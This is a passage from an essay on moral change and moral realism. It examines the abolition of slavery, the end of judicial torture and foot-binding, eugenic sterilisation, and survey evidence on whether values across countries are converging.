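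Haskell's theory is attractive to realists because anyone who came to feel responsible for slavery through buying sugar had learned something true, since these purchases did help to keep sugar plantations in business. But the theory has trouble explaining the Dutch. They were among the most commercial people in Europe, with merchants used to long contracts and distant partners, yet they had no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Markets may have made such a movement possible without ensuring that one would arise.

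In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown looks for the missing cause in politics. He explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances in which abolitionists could organise. During the war, Britons mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans answered that Britain had grown rich by carrying slaves. Both sides thus made slavery a measure of national virtue. After losing the colonies, Britons worried about their empire's moral character, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore it. American independence also removed the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas from the empire, where they could have joined the West Indian planters in resisting abolition.

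Religion and party politics then strongly influenced Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape trace the movement's strength to Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Methodists and Baptists, and their evangelical allies within it. These Protestants thought slavery was part of a general corruption for which God would punish the nation. The three largest groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, but Parliament was so evenly divided that they sometimes held the balance of power. In 1832 they helped the Whigs win a decisive election and could then insist on emancipation.

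Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists cared less about universal human equality than about saving England. That motive may explain their effort, but not why they thought slavery was wrong. People who expect God to punish their country for slavery must already believe that slavery is a sin.

### The resistance of enslaved people

The largest successful slave revolt began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony in the Caribbean. Two years later, French officials who needed soldiers against Spain and Britain declared the rebels free, and in 1794 the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 and sent an army to retake Saint-Domingue, but the former slaves defeated it and founded Haiti in 1804.

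This is close to what Railton would expect. A group whose interests the law ignored rose up after a revolution had weakened the authorities, and made slavery unworkable. But the rebels did not change the norms of slaveholders elsewhere. Slave ships took 771,000 captives to the Americas in the 1790s, almost as many as in the 1780s, the record decade, and France did not permanently abolish slavery until 1848.

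Revolts had more influence on British opinion when their leaders tried to limit the violence. According to Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, the leaders in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 sought to negotiate, and their revolts strengthened British abolitionists and increased the pressure for emancipation. Former slaves also argued their case in print. Topete (2025), in *Cugoano on Redressing Slavery*, discusses Ottobah Cugoano, who wrote in a 1787 book that people had a duty to overthrow colonial slavery, at a time when most white writers proposed limited reforms.

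Resistance alone does not explain abolition, because slaves have always resisted. Rome kept slavery for centuries after Spartacus's army terrified Italy. The Nation's *The New World Order* notes that it is easy to see why slaves fought for freedom but harder to see how they found allies in societies that slavery was making richer. In Britain, they found allies partly for the religious and political reasons given by Brown and by Kaufmann and Pape.

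### Slavery and the biases of the powerful

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks resistance gave people evidence about slavery as well as putting pressure on slaveholders. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she discusses the southern claim that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. Anyone could see that this claim was false, because slaves constantly escaped to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to become slaves.

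Anderson also thinks that powerful people are biased about morality even when they argue in good faith. The French philosopher Condorcet wrote in 1781 that slavery violated human rights, but he proposed to end it so slowly that many slaves would have waited decades for freedom. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted them recognised at once. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Condorcet might have answered that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy, but the slaves would still have suffered from the delay, and he did not ask them whether they accepted it.

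John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, is an even clearer example. He was a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade at the time. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of a lecture by Anderson, he came to look back on the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. His horror was therefore partly a result of the movement. He had seen what happened on slave ships long before most abolitionists had read about it, so he already knew about the suffering.

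Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, also treats emancipation as a test, examining how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States replaced slavery with paid work. White abolitionists often had a narrow idea of freedom. The historian Padraic Scanlan shows that many shared the planters' hope that black workers would become a grateful and respectful peasantry. According to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, the British emancipation law even forbade most of the tactics freed people could have used to bargain with employers, such as slowing down their work. Freed people resisted such limits, and Anderson argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on moral argument alone. She thinks they also partly corrected racist ideas about what black people could do.

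In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) uses this history to answer the circularity problem. Like Jaeggi, she judges a moral change by how it came about, and thinks we have reason to trust it if it reduced bias or resulted from people trying out new ways of living. This test works well when the two sides disagree about facts. If planters predict that freed people will starve or stop working, we can check by observing what happens after emancipation.

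Treating abolition as an experiment works less well when people disagree about what would count as success. Planters could point to falling sugar exports and call emancipation a failure, while a freed family growing its own food could call it a success. Anderson says that everyone affected should take part in interpreting the results, because moral principles are those that everyone could accept together. That seems right, but it is itself a moral principle that a slaveholder could reject. The experiment could correct his mistakes about how free people behave without giving him a reason to care about their freedom.

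### Abolition outside the British Empire

British pressure caused much of what happened elsewhere. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts ended about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Britain bribed or threatened other governments and stopped their ships. It fought a short war with Brazil in 1850, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban on importing slaves. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a network of treaties, backed by military force, that extended from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and both coasts of Africa.

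Elsewhere in the Americas, people often had their own reasons for abolishing slavery. Vermont was the first place in the New World to outlaw it, in 1777, before Britain had an organised abolition movement. Many Latin American countries ended it gradually in the decades after independence. Brazil was the last in the New World to do so, in 1888, after a campaign by its own abolitionists. According to The New York Review of Books, these abolitions generally went against economic self-interest. But all these places had colonial ties to Europe, and their people read many of the same books, so they were not isolated from one another.

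People outside Europe also decided to restrict slavery. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9, but gave up the ban within a few years. Korea freed most of its government-owned slaves in 1801, long before Western powers could press it to, though private owners kept theirs. These cases do not amount to several independent movements that ended slavery.

Brown thinks this rarity is a sign that abolition was not inevitable. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him, he argues that many civilisations questioned slavery, but only one persistent movement against it ever succeeded. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements, so that another could have succeeded if the British one had failed.

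This is good evidence that slavery could have lasted much longer in societies like ancient Rome or medieval China. It is weaker evidence about industrial societies, because industrialisation also began only once and then spread. We cannot know whether an industrial Japan or Brazil would have produced its own abolition movement if Britain had kept its slaves. Britain also suppressed the slave trade almost everywhere, so we cannot observe what other countries would have done by themselves.

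### How far abolition supports moral discovery

The idea that abolition followed falling profits is the weakest of the four explanations. Economic change still helped by letting people imagine a world without slaves and perhaps by changing what they felt responsible for. Pressure from enslaved people decided the outcome in Haiti and hastened abolition in the British colonies, but most slave societies had survived such pressure. The timing of the British movement was clearly contingent on a lost war and a divided Parliament, and the movement might well have failed.

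A simple version of moral discovery, in which people hear a good argument and act on it, also fails. Huemer can defend a weaker version, in which people tend to recognise that slavery is wrong when something reduces their bias. This fits quite well with who changed their minds. Opinion moved furthest among people who did not own slaves, and in Britain in 1833, signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. But we would see the same pattern if everyone were born with some sympathy for others and acted on it whenever doing so required little sacrifice.

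The history of free labour provides a slightly better test. Many Britons supported emancipation partly because they thought free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves. By the 1840s they knew this was false. If their opposition to slavery had depended on that mistake, we might expect them to have gone back to slavery, or at least stopped fighting the slave trade. They did start buying slave-grown sugar again, but they did not re-enslave anyone, and in 1850 Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw the African patrols. By then many Britons opposed slavery for its own sake. This makes it hard to treat their moral conviction as a mere cover for economic interest, though they could have held it just as firmly if there were no moral truth to discover.

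## Torture, foot-binding and reversals of moral opinion

The campaign against slavery lasted so long, and the economy changed so much meanwhile, that it is hard to tell what changed people's minds. The order of events is clearer for judicial torture in Europe and foot-binding in China, because both ended fairly quickly after lasting for centuries. A theory of moral change also has to explain changes that most people now regret, such as the spread of compulsory sterilisation and the return of torture in the twentieth century.

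### Why judges tortured suspects

In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a sixty-four-year-old Protestant, of murdering his son to stop him becoming a Catholic. According to *Inventing Human Rights* (Hunt, 2007), officials stretched his body with cranks and pulleys and forced water down his throat to make him name his accomplices. Calas replied that there could be no accomplices where there was no crime. An executioner then broke his bones with an iron bar and had him strangled after two hours. Voltaire made the case famous, and by the end of 1789 France had abolished judicial torture.

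In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), Langbein explains judicial torture by the rules of evidence. Courts in continental Europe needed either two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime. This rule protected people from conviction on weak evidence, but it also gave judges a reason to torture suspects. If neighbours saw a man run out of a house with a bloody knife and found a body inside, the judge could not convict him on that evidence, but could order torture to make him confess.

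English juries could convict on any evidence that persuaded them, so English courts seldom needed confessions. They rarely used torture, except in cases such as sedition and witchcraft. But the English still tolerated other kinds of cruelty. As Hunt notes, Parliament did not forbid burning women at the stake until 1790, and the bodies of some murderers still hung in chains until 1834. This contrast supports Langbein, because it suggests that the use of torture depended more on the rules of evidence than on how much people minded cruelty.

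Langbein argues that judges on the continent gradually stopped needing torture too. From the seventeenth century they could send suspects to the galleys or a workhouse on circumstantial evidence, without the full proof that a death sentence required. According to *The Painful Question* (2010), Langbein called it a "fairy tale" that Enlightenment philosophers ended torture, because its use had been declining in the major European countries since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

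### Did horror end torture?

Hunt thinks the change was mainly in how people felt. The American Prospect's *Rights Became Human* sums up her view as "sensibility first, reason second". In her account, eighteenth-century Europeans increasingly saw each person's body as separate and private. They used handkerchiefs, slept in their own bedrooms, ordered portraits of themselves and wept over novels about ordinary people. Traditionally, a criminal's pain had served to repair the damage to the community. Once people thought of the body as belonging to the individual, torture began to look like a violation.

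The dates do not entirely fit this order, because at least some of the horror at torture came after its decline had begun. Voltaire was angry about the religious bigotry behind Calas's conviction, but he did not object to judicial torture until 1766. By then Prussia had abolished it, and Voltaire cited the success of abolition abroad as an argument. The French lawyers who defended Calas in the 1760s did not object to torture either. They argued that he must be innocent because he had not confessed under it, which assumes that torture reveals the truth. Meanwhile, French appeal courts had been restricting the torture of unconvicted suspects since about 1750.

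The main argument against torture was that it measured a person's ability to withstand pain rather than the truth. Critics had said this since the sixteenth century, according to a University of Oregon page, but the argument drew more attention when the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria made it in 1764. His book had gone through some twenty-eight Italian editions by 1800. Hunt counts five new books advocating criminal law reform in the second half of the 1760s and thirty-nine in the 1780s.

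But Langbein's explanation does not cover everything. Austria's 1768 criminal code still regulated torture in detail, eight years before the country abolished it, so officials there apparently did not consider it obsolete. Calas's torture is also hard to explain by the rules of evidence, because the court had already convicted him. France kept torture after conviction until 1788, when the government suspended it in the name of "the moderation that humanity demands". So horror helps explain why governments banned the torture that remained, though it probably did not start the decline.

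Sympathy was not new either. Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, a French jurist who defended torture against Beccaria, argued that cruel punishments deterred crime because spectators identified with the person in pain. Muyart and Beccaria could agree that a criminal suffered as much as anyone else and still disagree about whether this was a reason to spare him. Sympathy could also encourage violence. The Nation's review of Hunt mentions petitioners in the French Revolution who urged the National Convention to be inhuman "out of pity and love of humanity".

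Much of what Europeans learned about torture was that it was a bad way to find out who was guilty. Someone who had always thought that courts should punish only the guilty could turn against torture for that reason, without any new moral insight. Beccaria's objection to cruelty toward the guilty is a better candidate for the moral discovery a realist might see here, because Muyart knew the relevant facts and still rejected the objection.

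### A custom no family could leave alone

For centuries, most Chinese parents who could afford it bound their daughters' feet. From the age of about six to eight, a girl wore tight bandages that bent her toes under the sole and eventually produced a foot about four inches long. The process was agonising, and by one estimate about a tenth of girls died. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, asks why parents who loved their daughters did this, and why they then stopped within a generation. (He is not J. L. Mackie, the error theorist.)

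Foot-binding probably began around the imperial court about a thousand years ago. Mackie thinks that it kept the concubines of powerful men from running away or meeting lovers, and that lower-ranking families copied it to help their daughters marry upward. Eventually it became a condition of a respectable marriage. Parents who disliked it could not safely give it up alone, because their daughter might never find a husband. The Manchu emperors tried to ban it in 1665 and failed. Liberal scholars criticised it throughout the nineteenth century, without much effect.

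Mackie compares such families to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting down, but anyone who sat down alone would see nothing. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of conventions, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose a marriage market contains 101 families. For any one family, let *x* be the number of the other 100 that leave their daughters' feet natural. Binding is worth 0.2*x* to the family, because small feet stand out more when fewer girls have them. Natural feet are worth *x* − 30, because they are healthier but ruin a girl's prospects unless enough other families accept them. A campaign that teaches people about the harm of binding might reduce the value of binding by 8.

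| Other families choosing natural feet | Value of natural feet | Value of binding | Value of binding after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | −8 |
| 20 | −10 | 4 | −4 |
| 35 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 70 | 20 | 12 |

If everyone binds, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −30. The two choices are equally good when *x* − 30 = 0.2*x*, so the tipping point is *x* = 37.5. Once 38 other families have stopped, every remaining family is better off stopping too. The campaign lowers the tipping point to 27.5, but it cannot end the practice by itself, because a family that stops alone is still worse off.

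Now suppose that 35 families promise one another not to bind their daughters' feet. Each can rely on 34 others, so natural feet are worth 4 to it, up from the 0 it got when everyone bound. Before the campaign, families outside the group would still prefer binding, which is worth 7 to them, over natural feet, which are worth 5. After the campaign, binding is worth −1 to them, so they prefer natural feet. As they switch, natural feet become more attractive to everyone else.

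Missionaries founded the first society of this kind in 1874. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the daughters could count on finding husbands. A Chinese society headquartered in Shanghai from 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie says that members are no longer tempted to break the pledge once the group is large enough to benefit them. This isn't quite right in the example, because before the campaign a member could gain by secretly binding (6.8 instead of 4). A public pledge, which would disgrace the family if broken, could therefore have mattered even in a fairly large group.

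### Pledges, honour or handwork?

The speed of the change fits Mackie's model. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. General modernisation explains this less well, because Chinese marriage customs changed later and more slowly. An American missionary also reported in 1865 that the only families who did not bind their daughters' feet were too poor to do so, so one might have expected growing wealth to spread the custom.

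Mackie also predicted that public pledges could help end female genital cutting in parts of Africa, where it was a condition of marriage, as foot-binding had been. The prediction held up fairly well. In a later chapter, he reports that villages in Senegal had come up with such pledges without knowing his theory, and that the idea was spreading to their neighbours.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives more weight to national honour. He defines honour, in an interview with Big Think, as an entitlement to respect under some code. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he argues that the case against foot-binding was well known long before the practice ended. The Anisfield-Wolf Book Awards quote his conclusion that it was not as if "people were bowled over by new moral arguments". Instead, he thinks, educated Chinese people became ashamed of how foreigners saw their country.

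Appiah's explanation is compatible with Mackie's. According to *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), Appiah also credits the organisations whose members made public pledges. Shame may explain why the first families joined, and Mackie's model may explain why so many others followed. But honour can also protect a custom. When British officials tried to forbid genital cutting among the Kikuyu in Kenya, Jomo Kenyatta made defending it a nationalist cause. Chinese people had likewise taken pride in foot-binding as a custom that set them apart from barbarians. Appiah therefore has to explain why wounded pride turned the Chinese elite against foot-binding instead of making them defend it.

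Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer an economic explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), which draws on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women from rural China. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at useful handwork such as spinning. When factory-made yarn and cloth replaced what the girls produced, mothers had less reason to bind their daughters' feet. Gates had found in the 1990s that rural women rarely remembered hearing any propaganda against foot-binding, which casts doubt on explanations based on campaigns and pledges.

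Mackie replied that rural families may have copied urban ones without hearing a campaigner. He also thought that Gates's findings could supplement his own account, since families weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the work she could do. This seems reasonable. Pledges probably mattered most among the urban elite, while the decline of handwork mattered most in the countryside. Mackie's model still helps explain why the change was so fast and why it lasted. Once nearly everyone has natural feet, a family that starts binding again only harms its daughter. A moral change can therefore last a century even if nobody has discovered a moral truth.

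### Did parents change their moral beliefs?

In Mackie's account, parents could want their daughters to be healthy and marry well both before and after foot-binding ended. They bound their daughters' feet when a good marriage required it and stopped when it no longer did, so their basic moral standards need not have changed.

Mackie describes a survey that shows how far practice can differ from moral opinion. In 1980 a researcher questioned 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia, where nearly all girls underwent genital cutting. Although 60% of the women thought that the practice should end, 66% planned to have it done to their own daughters. A historian who knew only how these women acted would have wrongly concluded that most of them supported the practice.

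Some beliefs about foot-binding probably changed. Many people had thought that it was good for a woman's health and that a woman with natural feet would be an unfaithful wife. Mackie calls such beliefs traps, because a family could test them only by risking a daughter's future. Once enough girls had grown up with natural feet, anyone could see that the beliefs were false. But these were factual mistakes, and a relativist can accept that people correct such mistakes.

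A realist could point to the critics who condemned foot-binding when doing so brought them no benefit. These critics may have recognised that it was wrong to cripple a child, but most parents stopped for other reasons, so the end of foot-binding is weak evidence that a whole society came to see a moral truth. Most people are now horrified by the practice, perhaps in large part because they no longer have anything to gain from it.

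### Reformers who wanted sterilisation

Eugenic sterilisation is a different kind of case, because many educated people accepted a new argument and quickly acted on it. Eugenicists claimed that disability, crime and poverty were largely hereditary, and that society could reduce them by preventing some people from having children. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing compulsory sterilisation. About thirty other American states followed, and Denmark, Germany, Norway and Sweden passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1934. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under the American laws and about 400,000 in Nazi Germany.

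Outside Germany, many supporters of eugenic sterilization were doctors, scientists and social reformers who considered themselves progressive. Social Democrats governed both Denmark and Sweden when those countries passed their sterilization laws. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, in the case of a young woman named Carrie Buck. The Catholic Church, which many of these reformers thought backward, was among the most consistent opponents.

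These laws are an exception to Huemer's claim that it is hard to find an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Virginia and Sweden kept theirs until the 1970s, three decades after the Nazis had shown how far such policies could go. Someone in 1930 who judged moral progress by the opinions of educated people in rich, stable countries might well have counted sterilisation as progress.

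### The return of torture

Torture continued after judges stopped ordering it. In the late 1930s, the Soviet police beat prisoners to obtain confessions for political trials. French soldiers tortured suspects during the Algerian War, more than a century and a half after France renounced judicial torture. After the attacks of September 2001, American interrogators subjected prisoners to waterboarding, a form of torture similar to what Calas suffered.

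Langbein's theory helps explain this. European courts no longer needed confessions to convict ordinary criminals, so they had no reason to bring back the old procedure. Torture returned where officials thought they needed it. Soviet leaders wanted confessions to make their accusations believable, and armies wanted information.

Courts once tortured openly, under published rules, whereas modern governments usually hid torture or called it something else. Public opinion also changed, but less than practice did. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2016, about half of Americans said torture was acceptable in some circumstances.

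### Can bias explain reversals?

Huemer can say that bias sometimes overcomes people's ability to recognise moral truths. Hopster objects that such explanations provide little historical insight and are sometimes ad hoc. Saying that the Nazis were extremely biased, for example, does not explain why so many Germans became more biased in the 1930s. A realist who attributes every liberal change to insight and every illiberal one to bias also makes the theory impossible to refute. Believers in inevitable progress similarly treated local regressions as temporary or as mere aberrations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

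To avoid this, a realist has to identify bias without first deciding which moral view is correct. She could ask whether the people making a decision bore any of its burdens, whether those who did bear them had a fair hearing, and whether the decision relied on false claims. She would also have to apply these tests to changes she approves of.

Carrie Buck's case fails all of them. The judges who approved her sterilisation risked nothing. Her lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and did little to defend her. Witnesses said that she, her mother and her baby daughter were mentally deficient, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll. We can recognise these faults without assuming that compulsory sterilisation is wrong, so blaming bias is not just an excuse here.

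But eugenics creates another problem for realists. Smyth argued that security, education and contact with other people improve moral judgment, and the supporters of eugenics had plenty of all three. Huemer thinks that reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents, but many eugenicists were reformers of this kind. A realist can answer that education does not help much when educated people decide what happens to others without hearing from them. This is plausible, but it means that we cannot trust a moral view, including a liberal one, just because it is popular among the educated.

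Buchanan and Powell's idea that threats narrow moral concern explains the return of torture well. Torture returned during political terror, colonial war and terrorist attacks, when governments believed that they faced dangerous enemies. The idea explains sterilisation less well. Indiana faced no comparable emergency when it passed its law in 1907, and Sweden kept its law through decades of peace and prosperity. Eugenicists did describe the "feeble-minded" as a danger to society, and many of the laws came during the Depression. But if any disliked group can count as a perceived threat, this explanation becomes as hard to refute as the appeal to bias. Its supporters need to measure people's fears before a reversal rather than infer those fears from the reversal itself.

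Drift explains reversals most easily, since it lets opinion move in any direction. But in the simple drift model, views reverse at random, regardless of events. The sterilisation laws instead spread within about thirty years among countries whose scientists and officials read one another's work, and torture returned mainly during wars and political repression. Imitation, fear and the interests of the powerful explain these patterns better than chance does.

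### Argument, interest and feeling

Arguments against torture and foot-binding had little effect for a long time. The arguments against torture became much more persuasive once judges could convict without confessions, and those against foot-binding once parents could find husbands for daughters with natural feet. The arguments still gave people who were now free to change a reason to do so and a direction in which to change. Widespread horror seems to have come late, so we can learn little from the strength of our own horror about why our ancestors gave a practice up.

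Eugenics followed the reverse order. A new argument persuaded many educated people within a few decades, perhaps partly because they expected the harm to fall on other people. Sterilisation is a better example than torture or foot-binding of influential people hearing a new moral argument and promptly acting on it, but it is also one of the changes that realists most want to call a mistake.

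## Whether moral values are converging today

Historians have to infer past attitudes toward torture or foot-binding from laws, pamphlets and diaries, but for the past few decades researchers have been able to ask people directly. The World Values Survey includes the same questions every few years for representative samples in dozens of countries. Researchers can use its data to test, at least for recent times, Huemer's claim that attitudes are moving toward liberal values in nearly every country.

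### Forty years of answers

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed survey answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. They used 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey. For some questions, people rated how justifiable something is, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For others, they said which qualities children should learn. Jackson and Medvedev converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average. They then measured how spread out these averages were in each round, using the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a country's average and the overall average.

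The spread between countries' answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions, whereas convergence should have shrunk it. Between the first round and the last, the spread rose by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most. The general trend was much weaker than these increases.

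Values can diverge even if no country moves backwards. The table shows invented scores for the acceptance of divorce in four countries.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Country C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Country D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

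Between the first two surveys, C and D become more accepting while A and B don't change. The average rises, but the spread quadruples. If A and B later catch up, the spread disappears. Divergence over a few decades can therefore be followed by agreement, but it can also be permanent.

The real data mostly resemble the first two columns. Acceptance of the seven most divergent items, with obedience scored in reverse, rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes in 2000, and both roughly doubled theirs by 2020. Over about the same period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

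Some countries moved in opposite directions. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18% and 49% did. On divorce, Australia went from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan only from 0.10 to 0.15. Jackson and Medvedev describe the two countries' first answers as fairly similar, which is true of obedience but not of divorce.

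The survey added countries over the years, and a more varied group would show a larger spread in values even if nobody had changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds, and again with a fixed group of 33 countries. Values diverged in both groups, but in the fixed group they were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and for the seven most divergent questions most of the increase came before the last few rounds. Perhaps other countries have begun to catch up, or perhaps the most accepting countries are nearing the top of the scale.

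Neighbouring countries have meanwhile grown more alike in their values. Rich countries still tend to share values with other rich countries, but geographic distance now predicts differences in values about twice as well as it did in the first round. South Korea and Singapore, for example, have more similar values than New Zealand and the Netherlands. Countries with similar religions also have more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

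### Convergence on what?

These results contradict the idea that the whole world is now converging on liberal values. However, Huemer's argument covers more than the last forty years, and the seven questions on which answers diverged most concern sexuality, family life and the ending of life, not slavery, torture or wars of conquest. Pollsters seldom ask about practices that nearly everyone condemns, so a survey of current controversies can easily miss agreement that people reached earlier. It is also debatable whether all seven questions concern liberal values in Huemer's sense. Accepting gay people is obviously connected to the moral equality of persons, but someone may oppose euthanasia out of respect for the dignity of the individual.

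A realist could add that abolition once looked like divergence too. By 1840 Britain had freed its slaves, while Brazil, Cuba and the American South had not, and national attitudes were probably further apart than in 1740. But the later agreement owed a good deal to British warships, and a realist who expects Asia and Africa to follow Europe on divorce needs a reason to think they would do so without pressure.

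Hanson attributes liberal values to wealth. If wealth has the same effect everywhere, acceptance should have risen as fast in the Asian countries that grew rich as it did in the West. Hong Kong moved in the expected direction, but more slowly than Canada. In *World Value Drift*, his comment on Jackson and Medvedev's results, Hanson accepts that the rest of the world isn't following the rich West. He adds that elites elsewhere are probably much closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. That may be right, but he gives no figures. Also, if people adopt views because elites hold them, their agreement is weak evidence that the views are true.

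*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, published in 2025, reports that norms for everyday behaviour have changed in a common direction across societies. It draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms, such as whether a behaviour is appropriate in a given situation. Norms had become more permissive overall than they were twenty years earlier, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. This doesn't conflict with Jackson and Medvedev's finding, because societies can all move in the same direction while growing further apart. The norms concern manners more than the questions Huemer had in mind, although growing disapproval of inconsiderate behaviour fits his picture of increasing respect for other people.

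### Europe's new divide

European surveys show in more detail how neighbours become more alike while blocs grow apart. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) compared surveys from 46 European and formerly Soviet countries between 1990 and 2014. They measured "emancipative values" on a scale from 0 to 100. These values combine support for personal autonomy, equality between the sexes, choice in matters such as divorce and abortion, and people's right to a say in decisions.

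Around 1990, the old Iron Curtain only loosely separated liberal from illiberal countries. Belarusians scored as more liberal than the French or Italians, and Poles as less liberal than Turks. By the end of the period, the formerly communist countries that had joined the European Union had moved toward Western Europe. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 points a year in EU members and countries oriented toward the EU, and fell by 0.28 points a year in members of the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. At these rates, the gap between the two groups would widen by about 13 points over twenty years.

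Akaliyski and Welzel think these values became a badge of Western identity. People who saw themselves as part of the West embraced them, and governments that defined their countries against the West encouraged people to reject them. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern, since economic output per person more than quadrupled in both Russia and Turkey between 1990 and 2011 while their scores fell. But more developed countries tended to liberalise faster, so wealth probably still mattered.

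The evidence for the role of identity is indirect. Akaliyski and Welzel infer it from religious traditions, from how much the EU's founding members trusted other nations, and from polls on which bloc people wanted to join. The Eurasian Economic Union only began operating in 2015, after the last of these surveys, so membership can indicate a country's orientation but can't have caused the fall. The fall may also be less general than they report. Missing data forced them to use a shortened version of the index. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, an appendix to a critique of Welzel's work, uses the longer version and surveys up to about 2021. It shows a slight rise in Russia, no change in Belarus and a clear fall in Kyrgyzstan.

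The appendix covers 29 countries that the American organisation Freedom House did not rate as free in 1995. Their average score on emancipative values, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.35 to 0.36. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43, but Bangladesh fell from 0.38 to 0.30. In countries that were already free, the average rose. Welzel has published charts that show these values rising in the less free countries too. According to the appendix, they rise because he estimates past opinion from the age of today's respondents, assuming that older people still think as they did when young, and then adds a fixed increase for every year. This method would show a long-term rise in any country. It even implies that people in Saudi Arabia now have more liberal attitudes than Swedes had between the world wars.

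Akaliyski and Welzel remark that people who support the change in the EU call it "moral progress", while people in societies moving the other way would call it "moral decay". A realist has to say that one side is mistaken. But if Akaliyski and Welzel are right about identity, she can't assume that the more liberal side liberalised because it reasoned better. Poles and Russians may each have adopted the views of the group they wanted to belong to.

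### Which opinions gain ground?

Some evidence points to causes other than identity or wealth. The Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think opinion moves in a particular direction because some kinds of argument can persuade more people than others. Nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm and fairness, and later versions of the theory add violence and liberty to this list. Conservatives also accept arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, which have little effect on liberals. Opinions supported by arguments about harm and fairness can therefore win converts in both groups, while opinions that depend on purity win them mainly among conservatives. If people keep exchanging arguments, opinions supported by harm and fairness should gradually spread.

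To test this, researchers measure each opinion's "argument advantage" by asking people which arguments from a list could support the opinion and which could support its opposite. Souza (2020), in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country*, asked Brazilians these questions. On average, 14% thought a given argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty supported introducing the death penalty, and 30% thought it supported not introducing it. The death penalty's advantage is therefore 0.14 − 0.30 = −0.16, so the theory predicts that it will lose support.

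Strimling and three colleagues first tested the theory in 2019 with 74 issues from the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. As Souza reports, opinion had moved in the liberal direction on 58 of them, and argument advantage explained about half of the variation in how opinion changed. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says opinion on same-sex marriage changed fast because its supporters appeal to fairness, while its opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has changed more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

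People may credit opinions with better arguments because those opinions won. The researchers measured argument advantage after most of the changes had happened, when supporters of same-sex marriage had already persuaded much of the public that it was a matter of fairness. But Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, got much the same ratings from people who held an opinion as from people who rejected it. A forecast is a better answer to this concern, because nobody can adjust the ratings to fit a result that doesn't exist yet.

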